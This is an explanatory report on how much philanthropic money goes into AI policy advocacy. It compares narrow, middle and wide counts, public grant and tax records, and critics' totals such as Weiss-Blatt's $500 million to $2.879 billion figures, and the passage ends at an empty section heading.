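# How Much Philanthropic Money Goes into AI Policy Advocacy: The Estimates and the Disputes over Method

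## What money is being counted, and why do people want the total?

AI policy advocacy is work meant to change what governments do about artificial intelligence, though people disagree about how much the term covers. Companies pay for much of it, as do foundations and wealthy individuals, whose money goes to think tanks, policy fellowships, public campaigns, journalism and research. Many of these donors came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and many fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Published totals for their giving range from a few hundred thousand dollars for a single year to nearly $6 billion for all years so far, though the largest figure includes gifts to other causes.

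People use the phrase "AI safety money" for very different sums. One writer put the 2025 federal lobbying of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the writer ranks as the largest AI safety lobbying group, at $310,000. A digest of funders put the AI safety grants of a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, at about $400 million for the same year, roughly 1,300 times as much. Both figures could well be right, because the first covers one organisation's spending on one activity, while the second covers one funder's grants for every activity it supports, most of which involve no contact with a legislator. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) applied the phrase to $48 million that safety groups and individual donors had spent on candidates in the 2026 US elections.

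### From donor to activity

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest safety-aligned funder, meaning a donor or foundation whose AI giving aims mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's staff look for projects and recommend grants, most of which Good Ventures pays for. The recipient, usually a nonprofit, then spends the grant on salaries, computing time, events and publications.

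Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, is a typical recipient. The largest entry from Coefficient on Epoch's own list of donations, *Funders*, is $22,732,096 in October 2026 for "general support", which Epoch may spend on any of its work. Another entry, from March 2026, is $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. A legislator's staff might well use such a tracker, but Epoch can build it without advocating for any law.

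Coefficient's main AI fund pays for technical safety research, governance and policy work, and "capacity building", which mostly means bringing people into the field and training them, according to Research Connect's grants listing, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. For governance work, Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* gave a usual range of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so the Epoch grant is far from typical. Coefficient also funds work outside AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its commitments to the recommendations of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, at $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. Coefficient's total giving is therefore a poor measure of its AI funding, because it includes a lot of money for global health work such as malaria prevention.

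Some donors use an adviser instead of leaving the decision to a foundation. Longview Philanthropy mainly designs giving plans for rich clients and recommends grants to them. Forethought, a research nonprofit that hopes its ideas will change how AI develops, reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* that Longview and Coefficient had both evaluated it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. Those donors can pay the nonprofit directly. Money can also go first to an organization that makes its own grants, which is called regranting. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, received about $25.6 million in general support from Coefficient in 2025 and began making grants in 2026. A tally that includes both the money a regranter receives and the grants it makes can count the same dollar twice.

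The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety-aligned funder, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify because it receives gifts, campaigns in its own name and pays others. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, record that Elon Musk gave it $10 million when it was new. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 the institute had paid for 30 projects by people making online content about AI safety, and that its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

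For most of its history this sector spent little on policy. Campos and Schiff describe a small circle of donors in the 2000s who supported theoretical work on whether a superhuman AI could be kept in line with human values. Open Philanthropy began its AI programme around 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the sector shifted much of its attention from technical research to policy and governance. At about the same time, people began to debate how much money goes into advocacy.

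Other foundations fund AI work because of different concerns. Campos and Schiff distinguish the extreme-risk sector from an older AI ethics community, which concentrates on bias, transparency, jobs and the distribution of power, although they warn that the division is rough and the two share some goals. Humanity AI, led by ten philanthropies, is closer to the ethics community. In September 2026 it opened a $10 million call for community-led projects on education, work and the economy, and the arts and humanities, and said it would support efforts to shape how AI is governed, among other things (Humanity AI, 2026). Such grants can fund AI policy advocacy without being AI safety money. Little or none of the Gates Foundation's pledge of $1 billion over two years fits either category. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, describes spending on local-language models,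 health, teaching tools and advice for small farmers, and a foundation less interested in funding safeguards than in spreading the technology's benefits.

### Nonprofit forms and the legal meaning of lobbying

What a gift can pay for depends partly on the legal form of the group that receives it. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* describes the US 501(c)(3) as a charity in a broad sense that includes scientific and educational groups. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, but the group may lobby only a little and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as that work is not its primary purpose, but its donors get no deduction. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums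 on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

Groups often combine these forms. The Center for AI Safety is a 501(c)(3), and its Action Fund is a separate 501(c)(4) that does the lobbying. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group with support from tech workers, has a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) that together had raised $11.7 million by October 2026, according to Curi.

Lobbying has a narrower meaning in tax law than in conversation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) defines it as trying to influence legislation, which includes bills, resolutions, ballot measures and votes to confirm appointees, but not decisions by executive agencies or courts. Direct lobbying means communicating with legislators, their staff or other officials who may help to formulate a law, mainly to influence that law. Grass-roots lobbying means trying to influence legislation through public opinion.

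Under the tax definition, staff at a 501(c)(3) think tank are lobbying if they ask a senator's aide to support a bill on AI testing. Urging the Commerce Department to tighten its export rules for AI chips doesn't count, because the department is making a rule, not a law. BoardSource's *What is Lobbying?* lists several other exclusions: discussing broad issues without reference to a particular bill, publishing a nonpartisan analysis of a bill, and testifying before a legislative committee that has requested the testimony in writing. An institute could do these excluded activities full time, have some effect on what Congress passes, and truthfully report no lobbying.

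By default, the IRS bars charities from making lobbying a "substantial part" of their activities, a limit that Political Law Briefing (2026) calls vague. A charity that wants a clearer rule can file a 501(h) election to be judged by its spending instead.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act, under which organisations file public reports on federal lobbying, defines lobbying differently from tax law. It covers contacts with senior executive-branch officials about regulations and policies, but not appeals to the general public. The think tank's approach to the Commerce Department could therefore count as lobbying under the disclosure law but not under tax law. A small lobbying figure under either law is good evidence that a group spends little on the contacts that law covers, but weak evidence that the group has little influence on policy.

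### Narrow, middle and wide counts

Most of the published totals make sense once it is clear which activities they include. Three definitions cover nearly all of them.

The **narrow count** covers lobbying and explicit campaigning for policies. In August 2024 Coefficient gave $3 million in general support to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress on AI, and almost anyone would include that grant. But general support also covers costs such as rent, so a stricter count would include only the part spent on lobbying.

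The **middle count** adds policy research, policy fellowships, and journalism or public communication about AI. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement that is paying for news coverage of AI. Reporters funded this way don't lobby officials, but people who include the money do so because coverage affects what voters and officials worry about.

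The **wide count** includes every grant meant to reduce AI risk, including those for technical research and training. One example is Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood Research, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Redwood studies, mostly through experiments on models, how to keep AI systems from doing harm even when they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Regulators may use the results, and whether that makes the grant advocacy is the hardest dispute over method to settle.

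If these three sums were all the money there was, the narrow total would be $3 million, the middle total $13 million and the wide total $49 million, even though everyone agreed on every payment. Real totals differ in much the same way, because research and training grants are so much larger than grants to groups that lobby. All three counts exclude election spending, since super PACs campaign for candidates and their money does not come as charitable grants.

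### Who uses the totals

Critics of the safety movement use large totals to argue that a few rich people have bought influence over public opinion and policy. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations in the field and traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. That figure covers a wide range of efforts to study or mitigate existential risk, but Sacks treated it as the budget of a publicity campaign.

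Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, against 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides their philanthropists, so the poll cannot show that donors caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the more specific objection to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. Weiss-Blatt's claim that the movement is "top down" is better supported, but it depends on how few donors there are and would be just as strong if the total were half as large.

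*The $43 Billion Machine*, from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a higher total. It says a network of donors around effective altruism and the AI company Anthropic has spent $5.9 billion so far and pledged another $37.8 billion. It cites these sums in calling for scrutiny of fellowship programmes and for a federal law that would override state rules on AI. Coefficient's grants make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion, which must include its giving to other causes, given what it had spent on AI by 2023.

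Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and industry-backed super PACs accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, see the attacks as a political effort by opponents of regulation to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation.

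Advocates of regulation want the total for the opposite reason, to show that industry outspends them. The writer who reported the $310,000 compared it with more than $100 million of lobbying by the AI industry in the same year. The comparison depends on a narrow count, and the writer acknowledged that hundreds of millions of dollars were flowing to safety research, as part of an argument that donors should move their gifts from 501(c)(3) groups to 501(c)(4)s. Figures for the other side's money can also motivate donors. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began political giving on AI after seeing the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by tech executives and investors.

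Donors and grantmakers also study the totals to find gaps. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* justifies the new fund by a shortage of quick, early-stage money for untested projects, which can exist even when a field has plenty of money overall. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive saw a different opening in paying for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, since regulators can later hire the people who have it. The interview also mentioned a projection that new giving to all causes, not only AI, would total about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

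A single total is of little use for this purpose, because a donor needs to know what the money already buys. The answer can depend on the search term used. The writer who urged donors towards 501(c)(4)s searched a list of 158 Coefficient grants from 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three for policy work. A reader replied with at least five more, each above $1 million, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

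## Which records show the money, and what do they leave out?

A search for the word "policy" finds only listed grants. Several public records cover parts of this money, but each exists for another purpose, such as taxing nonprofits or policing elections, and none has a category for AI policy. Some records appear within weeks of the spending, others almost two years later.

### Funders' own databases

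The funder's website is usually the quickest source for foundation money. Coefficient Giving's databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants, most of them within a few months, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Staff leave out a few because publicity could put a grantee at risk or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. Policy advocacy fits that description better than buying malaria nets does, so the omissions may matter here even though they are few. Under an earlier policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff decided case by case whether a grant got a page, and a backlog or a grantee's own announcement could delay publication.

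The grant entries are short. Open Philanthropy combined two grants to the Safe AI Forum into one entry of $1,167,513 for "work on AI policy", so a reader can't tell the date or amount of either. Another entry shows $6 million for the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, to spend at its president's discretion. It also shows that he chose RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which is more detail than many entries give. Staff also revise amounts after publication, so two people who download the list on different days can get different totals.

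Other foundations vary in how much they disclose. Ford Foundation's *General Support*, the record of a $1.25 million grant to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, lists approval, start and end dates, so researchers can spread the money over the right years. But Publish What You Fund's *Promises versus progress* found that only eight of the 26 foundations it studied kept an up-to-date public grant database. If a funder shows only selected "featured" grants, their sum is a minimum for its total grantmaking.

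### Tax returns

Tax returns are slower, but the funder has much less say over what goes into them. A private foundation such as Good Ventures files Form 990-PF, which lists its grants. Most other nonprofits, including 501(c)(4)s, file Form 990, and the useful details are in its schedules. The checklist in Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) explains who must complete which:

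| Schedule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| B | Contributors |
| C | Election campaigning and lobbying |
| D | Donor-advised funds, among other things |
| F | Activities and grants outside the United States |
| I | Grants of more than $5,000 to US organisations |

Small groups disclose much less. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* explains that a nonprofit with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shorter form, and one with revenue under $50,000 only has to notify the IRS that it still exists. A new campaign with one paid organiser may therefore barely appear in the records.

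Gifts take a long time to appear in tax records, even when everyone files on time. According to Cause IQ, the IRS received the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's returns for 2021, 2022 and 2023 on 15 November of the following year, the end of the usual extension. A gift made in January 2023 could therefore stay out of the tax records for more than 22 months. Good Ventures' financial year ends in June, which makes its figures hard to match with a calendar-year list. In January 2026, the latest return on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page was for the year to June 2024. It shows $377 million of charitable disbursements across all causes.

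### Following one grant

Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists an April 2025 grant of $11,510,081 over two years for "general support", made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The recipient is a think tank that works on AI policy and standards, international governance, and compute governance (the use of control over AI chips and data centres as a policy tool).

Good Ventures' text follows the standard wording of the funder's own database entries so closely that it hardly counts as a second source. The entry for an earlier grant, Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, gives more detail about how the money was to be used, listing $2,916,898 for staff salaries and other operating costs, including researcher development. The 2025 page leaves out the legal entity that received the money, the payment dates, and the split between research and advocacy.

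The institute grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also acts as a fiscal sponsor, lending its legal status and administration to other projects. *Rethink Priorities 2025 results 2026 plans and funding needs* (Davis, 2025) describes the institute's departure as "upcoming", so the money the institute received for at least part of 2025 should have gone into the parent charity's accounts.

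Rethink Priorities' return for 2024 does not cover the grant, which began after the year ended. An officer signed that return in October 2025, and it was still the latest one on the charity's *Transparency* page in May 2026. A return for 2025 would show a jump in income, since $11.5 million is more than half of the charity's 2024 revenue of $20.6 million. It would not show who gave the money, because the form combines all contributions into a few totals, and the public copy for 2024 omits the schedule of donors, as the law allows.

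The payer's return is more puzzling. April 2025 falls in Good Ventures' fiscal year ending June 2025. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists the largest grants in what is probably that year's return, and none went to the institute or Rethink Priorities. The largest was $10.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. A full payment would have exceeded that, and even half would have ranked seventh.

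Good Ventures may have paid later, or the money may have come by another route, since Rethink Priorities has often received money through intermediaries. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities* puts its recorded grants from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation at $21.0 million from 2020 to 2024, three times the $6.9 million from Good Ventures. The community foundation manages accounts for many donors, so its name on a return does not identify the person behind a grant. None of this is a reason to doubt the $11.5 million, but a tally built only from these returns would have missed it.

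### The Open Philanthropy Action Fund

Grants linked to Coefficient also come from bodies other than Good Ventures. Siviq's *Cari Tuna* connects Tuna to the 2024 tax returns of Good Ventures, two Coefficient entities, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the charity behind GiveWell. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). Private foundations owe a penalty tax on grants earmarked for lobbying, so donors who want to fund lobbying generally need an organization of this type.

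The Action Fund spent $58.6 million in 2024, and the annual figures that ProPublica has collected add up to about $348 million from 2016 to 2024. Most of the gifts that databases itemise went to other causes, such as criminal justice, housing, malnutrition and animal welfare. Kindora lists 29 gifts to US organisations from the 2024 return, worth $16.8 million. Seven of them clearly concern AI or went to AI organisations:

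| Recipient | Amount | Purpose on the return |
|---|---:|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2,948,728 | General support |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $400,000 | General support |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $180,000 | Bootcamp on cybersecurity |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | $110,000 | Policy research on AI in the EU and Latin America |
| Future Tech Insights | $100,000 | Public understanding of AI safety |
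| Ashgro | $31,495 | AI safety community-building |
| Virtue AI | $30,000 | Prizes at a competition |

These grants total $3.8 million, more than three-quarters of it for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Players Philanthropy Fund is a fiscal sponsor, so the fourth row doesn't name the group that did the research. For the previous year, Kindora's list includes $400,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for policy work on advances in AI and $341,660 to IFP Action for "AI policy".

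The grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation also appears in the main database. Open Philanthropy's entry lists it as $3 million over two years and does not mention the Action Fund. (The return's slightly lower figure would make sense if accountants had discounted the second year's payment by about 3.5%.) Readers will miss this grant if they search the database for the Action Fund's name or look among Good Ventures' largest grants. The sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, got a matching $3 million, according to another Open Philanthropy entry, and that grant does appear in Good Ventures' return. The same donors thus gave one policy operation $6 million through two payers, but only half of it appears in the filings of Good Ventures, the better-known payer.

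The itemised gifts also leave $41.8 million of the Action Fund's 2024 spending unexplained. The 2022 return suggests where such money goes. According to Intellispect's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, the fund gave $19.0 million to US organisations that year, $17.5 million to foreign recipients and $5.4 million to individuals in the United States. It spent a further $12.9 million on outside services, including $1.1 million for videography and translation by Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos. Kindora describes the fund's recipients as entirely American, probably because its data come only from the schedule of domestic grants. Anyone who relies on that schedule would miss an AI campaign in Brussels or one the fund paid for under contract.

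The lobbying line in a funder's return can also mislead. The Action Fund reported no fees for lobbying services in 2022, but according to the same return, grantees may use its money for direct or grassroots lobbying. Any lobbying they do with it belongs in their own filings.

### Lobbying reports and election filings

Federal lobbying reports are available much sooner. Organisations with lobbyists on staff file within 20 days of the end of each quarter and estimate their lobbying costs to the nearest $10,000. They also list the issues and bills they worked on and the parts of government they contacted. The $310,000 figure for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund comes from this kind of report. Each report gives a single total for all issues, so readers can't calculate how much a group with a broad agenda spent on AI. This is an even bigger problem for technology companies. The reports also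 leave out who funded the group.

In its election filings, a super PAC must identify everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and it files often during election season. But if a donor is itself a 501(c)(4), the filing may list only that group's name. When an operation pairs a super PAC with a 501(c)(4), as Guardrails Alliance does, the public can learn who funded the super PAC but not necessarily who funded the 501(c)(4).

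### Donors who do not appear

A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to publish its donors' names, and since 2020 most haven't had to give them to the IRS either. A charity reports its large donors to the IRS but can keep their names off the public copy. These rules cover most of the groups that do AI policy advocacy. Foundations' tax returns can reveal some of the donations, since they list grant recipients.

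That method fails when the donor is an individual. People who give to a think tank don't have to disclose it, and their tax returns are private. Gifts that Longview's clients make directly are also missing from Longview's returns, which show only grants made through its own entities. Siviq's page on Longview's US arm lists one of those grants, $219,000 to Rethink Priorities for work on AI governance in Europe.

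Donor-advised funds also hide the donor. The donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the charity on where to send the money. The charity's tax return lists the recipients but not which account each grant came from. A researcher can see that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation supported Rethink Priorities, but not whether the money came from one donor or many.

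Foreign disclosure rules sometimes help. The German parliament's lobby register contains the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, with an auditor's opinion. They give the institute's total spending, so researchers don't have to wait for its US return, but they don't replace a list of donors.

### Compiled databases and a model from science funding

Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, OpenBook and the newer EA Grants Database gather records of grants that funders have already published. They save a great deal of searching but leave out any grant that a funder kept private. When EA Grants Database launched, a reader noticed that its smallest entries looked like software errors, and the developer corrected them.

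Omissions are harder to spot. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists the institute's 2025 grants as $572,000, about a twentieth of the April grant alone. Sources also date the same records differently. Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the twelve months to June 2023 is on a 2022 form, but ProPublica lists it under 2023. Kindora labels the Action Fund's 29 gifts from 2024 "2025", while Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* assigns them to 2024. Someone who combines these sites without checking the returns could easily put a grant in the wrong year or enter it twice.

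Tax records can support much more systematic work. In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) extracted more than 10 million grants from 3.6 million machine-readable tax forms that 685,397 US nonprofits had filed for 2010 to 2019. To find the grants related to science, they listed the nonprofits that classified themselves under four categories covering research and higher education, then added public universities and the bodies that collect grants for them. Institutions on the list received 926,124 grants worth $208 billion.

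In that large dataset, the top 200 funders supplied 66% of the money, and 69% of funding relationships continued the next year. The typical grant hardly changed in size over seven years. If AI policy followed the same pattern, old tax returns would be a decent guide to current giving. Grants to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggest otherwise. Its 2025 grant was almost four times as large as the earlier one, though it may cover a longer period.

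The estimate by Shekhtman and colleagues also depends on which grants are counted. They put philanthropic funding of research institutions at about $30 billion a year, but grants explicitly for research or health came to only about $4 billion. Universities spend gifts on many things besides science, so the larger figure, like a total built from general support, includes money spent for other purposes. Coverage improved during the decade as more nonprofits filed electronically, which exaggerated the growth in giving. Among organisations with a return for every year from 2013 to 2018, giving still rose by 38%.

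It is unclear whether anyone has done the same for AI policy. Weiss-Blatt's map of the AI safety field is far smaller in scale. A full equivalent would have to start differently, because the IRS categories have no code for AI. The Action Fund's official category, for instance, is community improvement. Researchers would have to list the recipients by hand, find the fiscal sponsors behind projects that file no return of their own, and decide how to treat each grant whose only stated purpose is "general support".

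## How did critics reach totals of $500 million, $1 billion and nearly $3 billion?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose figures David Sacks relied on, is a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. Between December 2023 and October 2026, her published totals for spending on AI existential risk rose from $500 million to almost $3 billion. Part of the increase came from new grants, and the rest came from including kinds of money that her earlier totals left out.

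| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| December 2023 | $500 million | Grants since 2014, mainly from four funders |
| Undated | $883 million | "Publicly available data", with no funders or years named |
| Undated | $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | The two totals above plus a $665 million gift |
| November 2025 | More than $1 billion | Giving by a small circle of donors |
| October 2026 | $2.879 billion | Past grants, transfers to affiliated bodies, recommendations and projected 2026 commitments |

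### The first half billion

Weiss-Blatt published the first total in her newsletter on 5 December 2023 and repeated it later that month in Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of the year's debate about AI. She wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. The other funders she named were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, and the Future Fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

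She took her data from the funders' websites and from portals that collect their grants, including OpenBook and Vipul Naik's list. Others can therefore check her total, but it has the same gaps as those sources. She excluded money for nearer-term concerns such as jobs, privacy and disinformation, so her total leaves out the AI ethics side of the field.

Weiss-Blatt very probably worked from the AI safety field's own summary of its funding. In her Techdirt article, she quotes the exclusions without naming her source, but almost the same words appear in a funding overview written for people who want to work on AI safety. The overview excludes "effects on the labor market, fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation" and concentrates on "reducing risks from advanced AI (AGI) such as existential risks". Her version of these phrases omits only "the" and "(AGI)".

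The overview also covers the same four funders, and its figures for them add up to about $431 million. Two large cryptocurrency gifts, listed separately, bring the sum to $471 million, which she could fairly have rounded to $500 million. She may have seen slightly different figures, because the author has since revised the overview. If she did use it, the critics' first number was roughly the field's own estimate, and the two sides disagreed about the money's purpose rather than its amount.

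According to the Techdirt article, Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, said that the half billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria, which works out at $5,000 a life. A wide count is right for this argument because he was objecting to the total spending, however it was divided between laboratories and lobbyists. One can still dispute the $5,000 figure, or the value of the research that the money funded instead.

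### The $665 million gift

The Techdirt article put Elon Musk's share of the Future of Life Institute's funding at nearly 90%, which could only be true if the institute's largest gift were ignored. Five months later, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) gave a better account. It reported that Musk had been the main funder until 2021, and that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then donated $665.8 million in Shiba Inu, a "memecoin" (a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke). Musk's early gift of $10 million is 1.5% of that amount.

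Weiss-Blatt also corrected her totals. In an undated X post, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she said the data behind two summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the gift. With the gift included, the totals were "closer to $1.1 Billion & $1.5 Billion". She put the overall figure at "over $1 Billion".

The post does not explain where the $883 million came from. It is $383 million more than the first total, and the difference could be new giving, a wider definition or both. The smaller sum is also slightly off, since $500 million plus $665 million is $1.165 billion, which rounds to $1.2 billion. Starting from the overview's $471 million gives $1.14 billion, another small sign that the overview was her source.

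Adding Buterin's gift more than doubled the first total, from $500 million to $1.1 billion. He had made the gift two years before she published the first total, so the increase does not show that funding grew. The gift also makes Buterin the biggest donor, with about 57% of the $1.1 billion, more than Open Philanthropy and all the other funders combined.

Yet in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt holds a different "specific trio" responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk: Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. She may well be right to leave Buterin out, because a single gift to one institute does not create hundreds of organisations unless the institute passes the money on. But if so, the restated totals, which include his gift, are a poor guide to who built the field. They also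 depend on counting the gift at its full announced value, which is open to dispute.

### From ecosystem money to policy money

All of these totals are broad counts. Weiss-Blatt described the $500 million as funding for an "ecosystem", which is accurate. But a few lines later in the Techdirt article, she wrote of an "influence operation" with an impact on AI policy, and of a campaign backed by tech billionaires. A reader could easily take $500 million to be the cost of that campaign.

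At least one columnist, Andrew Orlowski of the Telegraph, tied the $500 million to AI policy. He wrote in Spiked magazine that a policy obsession with AI had been "lubricated by some $500 million of effective altruists' money". Weiss-Blatt quotes him in *Publications*, a list of her work and press mentions, but her tally can't support his claim because it does not separate policy grants from the rest.

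A wide count mixes research funding with advocacy funding. For example, it includes the full amount of two grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2023. EleutherAI received $2.6 million for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside an AI model, and the Center for AI Safety received $4.0 million in general support. The month after its grant, the center released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was plainly meant to influence governments, but it can't have cost more than a small part of the $4.0 million, and the center also does technical research.

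A second "half billion" figure has added to the confusion. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly that much on a pipeline of talent to fight "rogue AI". They cited a July 2023 Washington Post article, which listed think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes, research funding and scholarships among the things the money had paid for. The figure is hard to reconcile with the $330 million that Campos and Schiff give for Open Philanthropy's AI programme up to 2023, though the Post may have included grants for building the effective altruism movement more broadly. If one funder had spent nearly half a billion, then half a billion was too low an estimate for the whole ecosystem.

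"Pipeline of talent" is still a better description than Orlowski's. The Philadelphia Inquirer similarly reported, with a looser figure, that rich tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over ten years convincing elite institutions that existential risk was a serious matter, and that people from that pipeline had found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This is a serious argument for caring about the wide count, because someone who held a scholarship may be drafting rules five years later, even though the scholarship did not pay for lobbying. But the Inquirer's wording makes all of the money sound like spending on persuasion, when some of it funded experiments.

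Weiss-Blatt and colleagues tried to show an effect on politicians by counting bills. Legislators had introduced more than 90 AI-related bills by mid-2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. But the count includes AI bills of every kind, and it covers the period just after ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI. Legislators would have had reason to introduce many AI bills without Open Philanthropy's influence.

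### Sacks's billion and the funder's reply

By November 2025, critics were citing a total of "more than $1 billion". According to Roytburg, the donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and Weiss-Blatt considered Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest.

The sum is believable. Open Philanthropy's $330 million up to 2023 and roughly $400 million for 2025 come to about $730 million, not counting its 2024 grants or any money from other funders. Buterin's $665 million gift would take the total well past $1 billion. The words "by far" are harder to justify if that gift counts, because it is nearly as large as Open Philanthropy's $730 million. They fit better if Open Philanthropy also gave a lot in 2024, or if Weiss-Blatt was thinking only of regular grantmaking.

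Sacks treated that sum as a publicity budget. He claimed in a post on X, according to Roytburg, that Open Philanthropy's funding had bought a global campaign about "Godlike" AI, and that public distrust of the technology was manufactured. But Weiss-Blatt's total also includes every technical grant on her list.

The movement's history also counts against him. The Inquirer described social media videos as a change of strategy for AI safety advocates, who had focused on elite institutions for the previous decade. ControlAI, one of the groups behind the change, sponsored an episode of the popular science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told the paper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". Miotti has an interest in saying so, since ControlAI works to close that gap, but he would probably not have made this complaint if donors had already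 spent a billion dollars on mass persuasion.

Weiss-Blatt's own research blames AI companies and the press for the alarm, as well as the donors. In the 2024 paper, she and her co-authors accuse the companies of "AI Panic Marketing", advertising a product's power by warning how dangerous it could become. As for the press, an editor at the Guardian had reported that its article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as the one on best cases. The paper also cites interviews with early signers of the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Most of those interviewed did not expect an apocalypse and were more worried about present-day problems.

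A narrower version of the charge is better supported. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton, argued that interest in existential risk had been "very strategically funded" by organisations that make it a priority. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote him to support their view that the interest did not arise organically. Kapoor's claim is about why so many people work on the subject. Grant records are good evidence for that claim, but much weaker evidence about why members of the public, most of whom have never heard of these organisations, distrust AI.

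Matthew Adelstein, the student who objected that the public worries about other dangers, also told Roytburg that the field is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt make it look. Weiss-Blatt's map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, which may use the same language without coordinating anything. Her claim that the movement is "top down" could still be true of the funding, because a few people can pay for hundreds of groups that act independently. But the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" suggests that the groups share a plan, which a shared donor doesn't prove.

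In reply, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that AI had enormous potential but also posed some unprecedented risks. The spokesperson said the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks and realise the benefits. This reasonably answers the charge of spreading doom, but it leaves open the weakest point in Sacks's use of the figure, which is whether $1 billion was right and how much of the money had gone to policy.

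Open Philanthropy was public about its interest in the subject. A few days before Roytburg's article appeared, the funder shared essays by its leaders in a newsletter (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Two explained why it funds work on both AI's benefits and its risks, and a third argued that AI safety and security need more philanthropic support.

### The $2.879 billion map

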